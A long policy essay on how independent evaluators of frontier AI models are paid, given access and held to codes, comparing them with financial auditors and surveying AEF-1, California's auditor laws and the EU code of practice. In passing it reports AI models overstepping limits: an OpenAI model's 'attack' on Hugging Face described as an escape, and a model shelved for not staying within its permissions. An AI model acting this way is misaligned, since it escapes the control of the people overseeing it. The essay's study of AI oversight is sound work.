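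California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made broader allegations when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. He said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. These are claims by one side in a lawsuit, and the number of incidents gives little indication of how serious each one was. If the case goes ahead, lawyers may be able to demand internal messages like those that revealed how Enron got rid of Carl Bass.

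There is also evidence that internal tests can stop a launch. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The decision suggests that commercial pressure does not always prevail, even when the product is a new flagship.

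It is less clear how much credit the evaluators deserve. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and another escape could have harmed it far more than a delay. Customers also don't want a model that does things they haven't authorised, so caution was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and that only people outside the company had reason to fear.

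### Whether anyone softened a finding

The agreements can't show whether an evaluator has ever softened a finding to please a developer. The nearest thing to an example comes from the Hugging Face investigation. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, but that the researchers said the main findings hadn't changed. This account is second-hand and doesn't make clear whether OpenAI was editing its own report or the researchers'. A company is entitled to set the tone of its own report, but if OpenAI edited the researchers' report, their statement is reassuring only about the facts and not about the tone, which can affect how seriously readers take a danger.

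OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted version of Transluce's report, so it can compare that version with the published one and see some of the changes. Transluce has also promised to disclose which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. But neither measure would detect a finding that an evaluator softened before anyone else saw the draft. For example, an evaluator who thinks a model's behaviour is "dangerous" might write "concerning" in the first draft because the developer will decide on next year's access.

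Even when outsiders can see that an evaluator toned down a finding, the change can be legitimate. A developer knows its own system better than the evaluator does, and may point out that a monitoring tool was switched off during a test or that the evaluator misread a log. Toning down the finding then corrects a mistake, just as a company corrects its accounts after its auditor finds an error. An outsider would need to see the evidence behind the change to tell whether the evaluator corrected a mistake or gave in to the developer, but the developer often has the right to redact that evidence.

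## Codes, standards and laws written for AI evaluators

The terms that METR, Transluce and others negotiated with developers apply only to the organisations that signed them. Other rules cover AI evaluators in general, but most are voluntary, and the strictest legal ones don't apply until 2029. Few are professional codes like the accountants', because they mostly bind developers or evaluation organisations rather than the individual evaluator who decides what to write.

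### Codes for individual auditors

ForHumanity, a nonprofit that certifies auditors of AI systems, has come closest to copying the accountants' approach. Its certified auditors must commit to its *Code of Ethics*, which is also meant to guide them when they face an ethical choice. The code sets out a "shared moral framework" and standards of professional conduct, and covers risks to human rights, equality and access to goods and services. This makes it mainly a duty-based code. An ethics committee updates it every year. This makes sense because AI changes quickly, and a code written for chatbots might not help with agents that break into other companies' computers. John Ladd, who doubted that an association could settle ethical questions by issuing rules, would probably have found the yearly updates odd.

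Losing ForHumanity's certification would be a much smaller penalty than losing an accountant's licence, because nobody needs the certification to test an AI model. The loss would matter only if developers, investors or regulators refused to rely on auditors who lacked it.

In December 2023, the newly formed International Association of Algorithmic Auditors planned to create a code of conduct, training courses and eventually its own certificate, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). Shea Brown, who ran the audit firm BABL AI and helped found the association, thought the debate about standards had overlooked the people doing the work, who "need to be professionals". One of the association's main principles was that auditors answer only to the public or a regulator, so they can't have financial ties to the companies they examine.

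Taken literally, that principle would forbid auditees from paying their auditors, because a fee is a financial tie. But some of the founders ran firms that sold audits, so they may have meant only other ties, such as shares. In that case, the main conflict of interest would remain. IESBA's position is less ambitious but clearer, since it accepts client-paid fees and classes them as a threat.

### The evaluators' own standard

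The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators now use. The first version dates from December 2025. An organisation that adopts AEF-1 completes a checklist for each evaluation, so readers can see which of the standard's minimum conditions it met.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies these conditions. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement it used. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. If it thinks it had too little access to judge a model properly, it says so in its public report.

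SecureBio also shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can point out confidential business information. Developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings", and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. This is a strong rule, but it may not hold if a contract gives the developer more control. Reuters reported that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review of a chapter of Anthropic's risk report. A developer with that power could block the whole report without redacting anything. SecureBio wrote its principles for assessments of models, so they may not strictly apply to this review, but the case shows how easily a developer's terms could override an evaluator's own standard.

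Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1 in detail in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. On the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators report whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

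Bak-Coleman describes two cases. In the first, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and METR still answered no on the checklist. In the second, someone who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR apparently disclosed them elsewhere in its report. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts also seems to cover a job offer. But an evaluator who sincerely believed that the offer made no difference could leave it out and still answer every specific question honestly. The accountants' fee provisions have the same weakness when a firm can decide for itself that a client doesn't provide a "large proportion" of its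 income.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't prevent a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment continue. No evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and such a stake would tempt an evaluator to be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient. Still, American heart specialists treat this kind of tie as a conflict when they write medical guidelines. An expert with links to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

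The hardest gap to close is an evaluator's hope of getting access to a developer's next model. Disclosure does not remove that hope, and since every evaluator that wants to test the next model shares it, disclosing it would not help readers decide which reports to trust.

The Forum's members also wrote the rules they apply to themselves. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes the people and money they share. Many members depend on donors from effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, and some of their leaders used to work for developers or for other members. These ties are partly unavoidable in a small field where few people have the skills, but they give members little reason to write a rule that would exclude their own staff.

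AEF-1 also leaves out many people who judge AI systems, including all in-house evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied it to a set of evaluation projects, among them joint tests by several countries, and found that it fitted some imperfectly because the Forum had designed it for third-party evaluations of developers' systems.

### What evaluators asked of developers

In its open letter of September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum goes further than AEF-1 on some points, because it asks developers for things that evaluators can't arrange alone. Under *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), embedded evaluators should not accept any reward that depends on their findings or have other significant business with the developer. AEF-1 handles many conflicts through disclosure, but this condition would exclude some evaluators, probably including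 Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies.

The letter allows developers to redact what evaluators publish only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It calls for evaluators to have direct contact with the company's board, and for developers to encourage them to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

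More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter when the AI Evaluator Forum published it. But developers face no penalty for ignoring it, and the Forum wants such conditions to become "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

Developers have tended to describe outside evaluation in weaker terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), written for an association of developers, says that outside assessments "may help" to build confidence in safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". This justifies outside assessments only by their usefulness, so a developer already confident in its own tests could decide that one wouldn't help. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a pledge to work with "an independent external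 auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported, but it is also voluntary.

### Ethics standards for people who aren't accountants

IESBA has already written a code for people from several occupations who do the same work. Its ethics standards for sustainability assurance are meant for anyone who checks company reports on matters such as emissions and the treatment of workers, whether or not they are an accountant. Companies increasingly publish such reports, and engineers and environmental consultants check many of them.

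The standards keep the five principles and the threats-and-safeguards method of the main code. IESBA lists sections on fees, conflicts of interest, long association with a client, illegal acts, moving between jobs at the client and the firm, and pressure to breach the principles.

IESBA can't expel an engineer who has never belonged to an accountancy body, so its standards bind such engineers only if someone with authority over the work requires them to comply. The international standard for checking sustainability reports requires them to follow ethical rules at least as demanding as IESBA's, and governments can require compliance by law.

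A similar code could suit AI evaluators, who include biologists, security researchers, programmers and policy analysts, because most of the threats on IESBA's list don't depend on what the evaluator is judging. For example, an evaluator who has to test a monitoring tool they built faces a self-review threat. IESBA already regards its code as neutral about technology, so it still applies to an accountant who audits an AI system. In *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation*, Peres Jorge (2026), one of the board's directors, warned that technology "multiplies" threats to independence, particularly when firms check systems that they also supply.

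An engineer checking emissions data has made no promise to accountants and might treat the ethics standards as more paperwork. Most of the sustainability standards take effect in December 2026, so it is also too early to know how people outside accounting will behave under them.

### Proposals for accreditation and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a much fuller system for auditing developers of the most capable models. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and staff would have to wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor. Auditors would also work under standard terms, to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

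Standard terms would stop a developer from choosing the evaluator that asks for the least access or gives up the most control over publication, but the developer could still choose the one with the most lenient judgement. Brundage and colleagues therefore also say it is urgent to explore ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Under their proposal for publication, the company could correct factual errors through a structured process, but the auditor would keep control of the conclusions. The public might see a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would see the full one. Each report would also state one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which is about the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible,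 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Stating the level could stop a company from presenting a few days of testing as a thorough audit.

For enforcement, Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators set up a tiered accreditation programme and that policymakers create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

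The proposal depends heavily on the second of these. If evaluators ran the accreditation programme alone, it would resemble the self-regulation of American auditors that failed before 2002. Many of the proposal's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Evaluators would gain from greater demand for audits, and established ones might gain from rules that keep newcomers out. But a body that could revoke their accreditation would also threaten their income, so the proposal isn't simply self-serving.

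The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution that would accredit and fund evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh, who works at the federation, told Jefferson Public Radio that the current arrangement risks repeating the mistakes of bond ratings before 2008, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pay into a common pool. That would remove the developer's control over fees, but evaluators would still need the developer to give them access.

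### The first state laws on AI auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone in California who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state from January 1, 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The registry should be ready by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

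Registered auditors may not do an audit if they have an interest that would "reasonably be expected" to impair their objectivity. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. An audit report must describe its limitations and any measures to correct the deficiencies the auditors found.

A June 2026 version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, also prohibited auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while auditing it. This ban is stricter than the question on AEF-1's checklist and would address job talks like those Bak-Coleman described.

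An auditor who breaches AB 1405 can be removed from the registry and referred to California's attorney general. Removal would be a serious penalty for a firm that depends on covered audits, because it could no longer do them in the state. But the law covers only audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests whether a new model can help somebody build a weapon may not be doing a covered audit. Licensed accountants can meet some of the requirements through the rules of their own profession.

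The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. They must report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for joining and the procedures for suspending or removing members.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 instead offers an incentive, because a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues the developer over harm caused by its model. The developer's lawyers will want an audit that helps its defence, so the incentive could increase both the demand for audits and the pressure on auditors.

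According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires some developers to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, in July 2026. The requirement takes effect in January 2028 and applies to developers of the most capable models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though they can still choose their auditor.

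People disagree about how much it helps to require assessments by law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, which can make it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Both are probably right, but without a legal requirement, a developer that does only the minimum might do nothing.

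### What California's experts recommended

Newsom also asked four outside experts to recommend stronger laws, and he released their proposals on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

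According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts also recommended licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that fail to stay independent or competent. They suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, much as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. If California did this, a developer could no longer replace an evaluator that had embarrassed it. But Gujarat also fixed the auditors' pay and repeated some of their measurements, so assignment alone might work less well.

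In October, Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, gave the state senate a reason for such a change. He said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep wanting to work with them. This is better evidence than Bauer-Kahan's account of what unnamed evaluators had told her, because Saurous was describing his own field on the record. Because he works at METR, his statement also suggests that evaluators can feel this pressure without taking fees.

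The recommendations aren't law, and California's legislature could not consider new bills until December 7. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and give them adequate access, information and time. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

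The code binds developers, not evaluators, and what counts as adequate access is still open to argument. Who counts as qualified also matters a great deal, because a very strict definition would let more developers say they had found nobody, while a loose one would let them hire whoever was easiest to please.

The EU's AI Office has begun to work on a definition. In July 2026 it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have the necessary expertise and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". A strict reading would exclude anyone the developer pays. A score can allow for degrees of independence, but its effect then depends largely on whether high marks for expertise can offset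 low marks for independence. The office says its views may still change.

Most other governments haven't gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions it examined relied on self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offered a choice between the two.

### Duties, purposes and penalties

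| Text | Whom it binds | Main justification | Penalty for an evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForHumanity's code | Auditors it has certified | Moral duty | At most, loss of a certificate that the work doesn't require |
| AEF-1 | Organisations that adopt it | Credible evaluations | Public criticism |
| Open letter of September 2026 | Nobody | Credible evaluations | None |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law, from 2029 | Reliable audits and public trust | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
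| California's SB 813 | Auditors who apply for the higher tier | Reliable audits and public trust | Loss of the state's designation |
| European code of practice | Developers that sign it | Control of systemic risks | Possibly a low score from the AI Office |

Nearly all of these texts justify the conditions they call for as means to an end. The open letter, for instance, says that evaluations need independence "to be credible". This is a good reason for a developer or legislator to support the conditions, but it is less useful to an evaluator who has found something alarming two days before a launch and thinks that softer wording wouldn't damage anyone's trust.

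The June version of AB 1405 also banned auditors from retaliating against employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. Such a ban can protect an evaluator who speaks up, but it doesn't include guidance on when and how to do so. The PCAOB's ethics standard provides that guidance for junior auditors who think a partner is wrong. The open letter covers disagreements between evaluators and the company, but not what an evaluator should do when her own manager tones down a finding to keep the developer happy.

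### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has had an audit law for one kind of AI since 2023, but employers seem to have largely avoided it. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

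The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and continue to use the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give job applicants. Some of the other employers won't have used such tools, so a missing report or notice doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law also covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer with a bad ratio therefore has an incentive to conclude that a manager makes the real decision and that the law doesn't apply.

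*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 people who worked under the law or studied it. Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and from the companies that made the tools, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit system. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem was, but the conclusion fits the small number of published reports.

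Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but rejected job applicants rarely know that software assessed them.

Hiring tools are simpler to audit than the most capable general-purpose models, and the law gave auditors a specific calculation to do. The law's main failures came before the audit, when employers decided whether they needed one. California's covered audits could have the same problem if companies decide for themselves which audits are "necessary for compliance with state law". Illinois' revenue threshold gives companies less discretion.

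### Protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53 also protects some in-house evaluators who report danger. The law, signed in 2025, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

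SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An employee who thought a model might harm a few people at a time would have a weaker claim to protection, unless the developer had also broken another part of the law.

Outside evaluators aren't employees of the developer, so this protection doesn't cover them. California's experts have recommended extending it to contractors and former employees. Even that extension might not cover METR's staff at Anthropic, because METR takes no payment and so may not count as a contractor.

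Another gap is that SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of three people dismissed by OpenAI, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that the three broke its rules on sensitive company information. Even if the two men are right, SB 53 may not help them, though other employment laws might.

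A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people because it covers contractors as well as employees. People who suffered retaliation could seek their old jobs and double back pay. An evaluator from an outside nonprofit could still lose access to the developer's next model, and getting an old job back would not restore that access.

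## Whether a code could hold AI evaluators to an unwelcome finding

The law gives evaluators who speak up only patchy protection, so much depends on whether they would report an unwelcome finding anyway. There is a serious argument that a code of ethics couldn't make them do so. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles were close to those of medical ethics. He thought principles worked in medicine because it also had four things that AI development lacked: common aims and duties to a client, a professional history, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and accountability. His argument was about people who build AI, and it applies less well to those who evaluate it.

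### The four things that AI development lacked

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, but the developers of an AI system, its users and the people it affects may want quite different things. A company's employees also answer mainly to its shareholders. Evaluators have a more definite aim, to find out what a system can do and how it behaves, and a nonprofit evaluator has no shareholders. But it has no equivalent of a patient either, since the developer provides access, donors often provide the money, and the public bears the risk. Accountants dealt with a similar problem by writing into their code that they act in the public interest. Evaluators could easily copy that sentence, but it would be harder to agree on what it means. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues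 that evaluations should help schools, employers and others who use AI, and criticizes current plans for concentrating on developers and catastrophes.

Much of medical ethics came from medicine's worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed American abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI had alarming failures in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, and they led directly to the promises of embedded evaluation. But those were failures by developers and their models, and evaluators haven't yet had a scandal like Arthur Andersen's, from which they could learn what they most need to forbid.

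Doctors rarely have to work from bare principles, because committees, licensing boards and earlier cases have turned those principles into ordinary practice. Evaluators have made the least progress here. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, reports that evaluators usually work out the criteria with each client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and co-wrote the paper with Kalkar, told Fathom that she helps clients define what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time". This may produce a sensible test, but it also gives the client being judged a say in what counts as passing.

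Accountability has changed the most. Mittelstadt pointed out that a software engineer expelled from a professional society could keep working. He also cited a meta-analysis which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced it and made it part of their culture. California will soon be able to remove some auditors from a compulsory register. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for verifiers, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence. But a federal draft from June 2026 would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would protect even an evaluator who had sincerely convinced herself of a milder conclusion.

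Mittelstadt also objected that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the businesses that employ them. A code for evaluators could easily do the same. A small nonprofit would be asked to risk its future by being honest, while the developer that created the risk had promised nothing.

### How evaluating AI differs from auditing accounts

An audit firm has many clients, but only a few developers make the most capable models. METR's pilot study of early 2026 covered four. An evaluator that divided its work equally among four developers would depend on each for 25% of it. The accountants' special rules for listed clients start at 15% of fees, and the evaluator would need at least seven equal developers to stay below that. The fear of losing other clients, which keeps auditors honest in DeAngelo's theory, is therefore weak for evaluators. But there are also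 few well-known evaluators, which gives them some power. If they all kept to the same code, a developer that wanted one to vouch for it would have trouble finding a more obliging one.

Even an evaluator that takes no fees has to worry about losing access, its main reward. METR, unusually, has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected its pilot study. It set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also let any company leave the study silently until the company had approved the release of its information.

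METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. It is more worrying that a company could have read METR's private report on it, disliked the report and withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part.

The same concern affected the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had edited the report themselves after feedback from OpenAI, and that their judgement calls had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. There is no evidence that they changed a conclusion.

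A code could help most before there are any findings. If every evaluator's code had prohibited silent exits, METR could have told the companies that it could not offer one, much as accountants under pressure say that their profession forbids a client's request. But one of the companies might then have refused to take part, and the public would have learned less. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what evaluators should be told and what they should publish.

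An auditor in a dispute can cite accounting standards, but an evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no settled standard of "safe enough" to cite. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by judging the developer's argument instead of the model. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR could say this without an agreed level of acceptable risk. A code could require evaluators to state plainly whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, which is close to what auditors already do. The developer could still reply that its conclusion was right and only the argument was poor.

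Deadlines make it harder to follow a code. The American procedure for a junior auditor who disagrees with a partner has several steps, and an evaluator with four days before a launch may not get through them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. An evaluator who reports every quarter doesn't have to choose between delaying a launch and keeping quiet. But a quarterly report may come out weeks after the launch, so evaluators would also need someone they could take an urgent finding to the same day. The paper also calls for clear escalation mechanisms.

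Finally, outsiders often can't check what an evaluator found. False accounts may come to light when the company runs out of money, but a dangerous model may never cause a disaster, or the developer may replace it before it does. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading developers at about two months. Even a second evaluator with full access might get a different result for honest reasons. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. These problems weaken penalties and reputation, leaving more to the evaluator's conscience. Outsiders would also have difficulty telling whether a code had strengthened evaluators' consciences.

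### An evaluator that takes no fee

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator tests whether a new model helps untrained people with a dangerous laboratory procedure. In a harmless version of the task, 7 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model and 2 of 20 succeed without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The evaluator's draft says that the model "substantially helps". Five days before the launch, the developer suggests changing this to "may offer limited help", and mentions that it will soon decide who gets early access to its next model.

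The evaluator earns nothing from the developer, but it would lose grants worth £1 million if it could no longer test the developer's models. It thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping its access if it publishes the draft and a 90% chance if it softens the wording. Softening is therefore worth £400,000 on average. If there is a 2% chance that anyone will find out, and discovery would cost it £5 million in lost donations and trust, the expected loss is £100,000. Under the earlier rule for when an auditor gives in, the evaluator would publish the draft only if its sense of duty were worth more than £300,000. The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare the remedies.

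| Change | Average gain from softening | Expected loss if discovered | Gap that duty has to fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | £400,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| A licensing body reads drafts, which raises the chance of discovery to 10% | £400,000 | £500,000 | None |
| A right of access that the developer can't weaken | Nothing | £100,000 | None |
| A right of access to models, but not to the staff's informal help | £200,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
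| Pooled funding that replaces £400,000 of the grants | £240,000 | £100,000 | £140,000 |

A duty to publish doesn't change what an evaluator stands to lose by publishing, but it requires publication anyway. It is open to an objection that auditors rarely have to answer. The evaluator's director may care nothing for the grants and want to soften the report to protect the public, because next year's model could be far more dangerous and only an evaluator with access could give a warning. An instrumental code whose purpose is safety has trouble rejecting this argument, since the director is appealing to the same purpose. The best reply is that the director will have the same reason to soften next year's report. If evaluators generally think this way, nobody can rely on a mild report, so their access does the public little good. A rule that evaluators must never soften a report to keep access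 makes sense for that reason, but the director probably has to feel bound by it as a duty to follow it when the stakes seem high.

In the table, a sanction works because somebody reads the drafts. Otherwise, the threat of losing a licence would have little effect. Evaluators can soften even a first draft, so the licensing body would also need to see the test results.

The right of access directly addresses the source of the pressure, as random assignment did in Gujarat. But a developer can honour it slowly or grudgingly. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to Reuters, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The fourth row of the table assumes that half the value of access depends on this kind of cooperation, which the developer could still withhold. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator whose decisions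 on access would be binding. They would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a proper finding, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

Pooled funding helps this evaluator least, because the evaluator never took the developer's money, and would do much more for a firm that depends on fees. Even for this evaluator, pooled funding and the weaker right of access would together reduce the gap to £20,000, and far more people would give up £20,000 than £300,000 to fulfil a duty.

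*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of twelve African evaluation projects, gives some support for putting access ahead of money. It found that evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, data or models were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval.

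### Licensed verifiers and a common fund

Several proposals would turn evaluators into licensed private verifiers. In the version that Fathom supports, the government sets standards for the results it wants and licenses organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part get some protection from lawsuits. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl reports that Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues the plan would "insulate the facts" about AI from the political decisions that follow. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023.

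Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks such verifiers would compete for developers' business by being quick, cheap and undemanding. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval. Strict agencies lost business at once, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Governments are also reluctant to destroy a large accounting firm because so few are left. A state with few verifiers could be just as reluctant to put one out of business, and Connecticut will approve no more than five for its pilot scheme.

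Scholl's claim that anything beyond the minimum would be "bad business" is too strong. Financial auditors also compete for clients, and studies of their records don't show that they routinely give in to them. But auditors fear lawsuits and can cite detailed standards. Verifiers without either would probably behave more like the rating agencies.

Hadfield and Clark offer a partial answer, in which a verifier could penalize a developer without ending its own income from that developer. A verifier that can only refuse certification loses a client whenever it does so. But a developer could still move to a more lenient verifier the following year. Fathom accepts that the field lacks shared rules on independence and wants codes of conduct, along with accreditors to supervise the evaluators. That would help if the accreditors examined the evaluators' work and not just their paperwork.

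A common fund would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. They don't think funding alone is enough, and call rules for the whole profession "equally indispensable".

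The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would start with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, so it would depend on the developers' willingness to keep paying. They see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, but the board still needs Meta to add more money. Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions to their fund compulsory, as they are for the American audit regulator.

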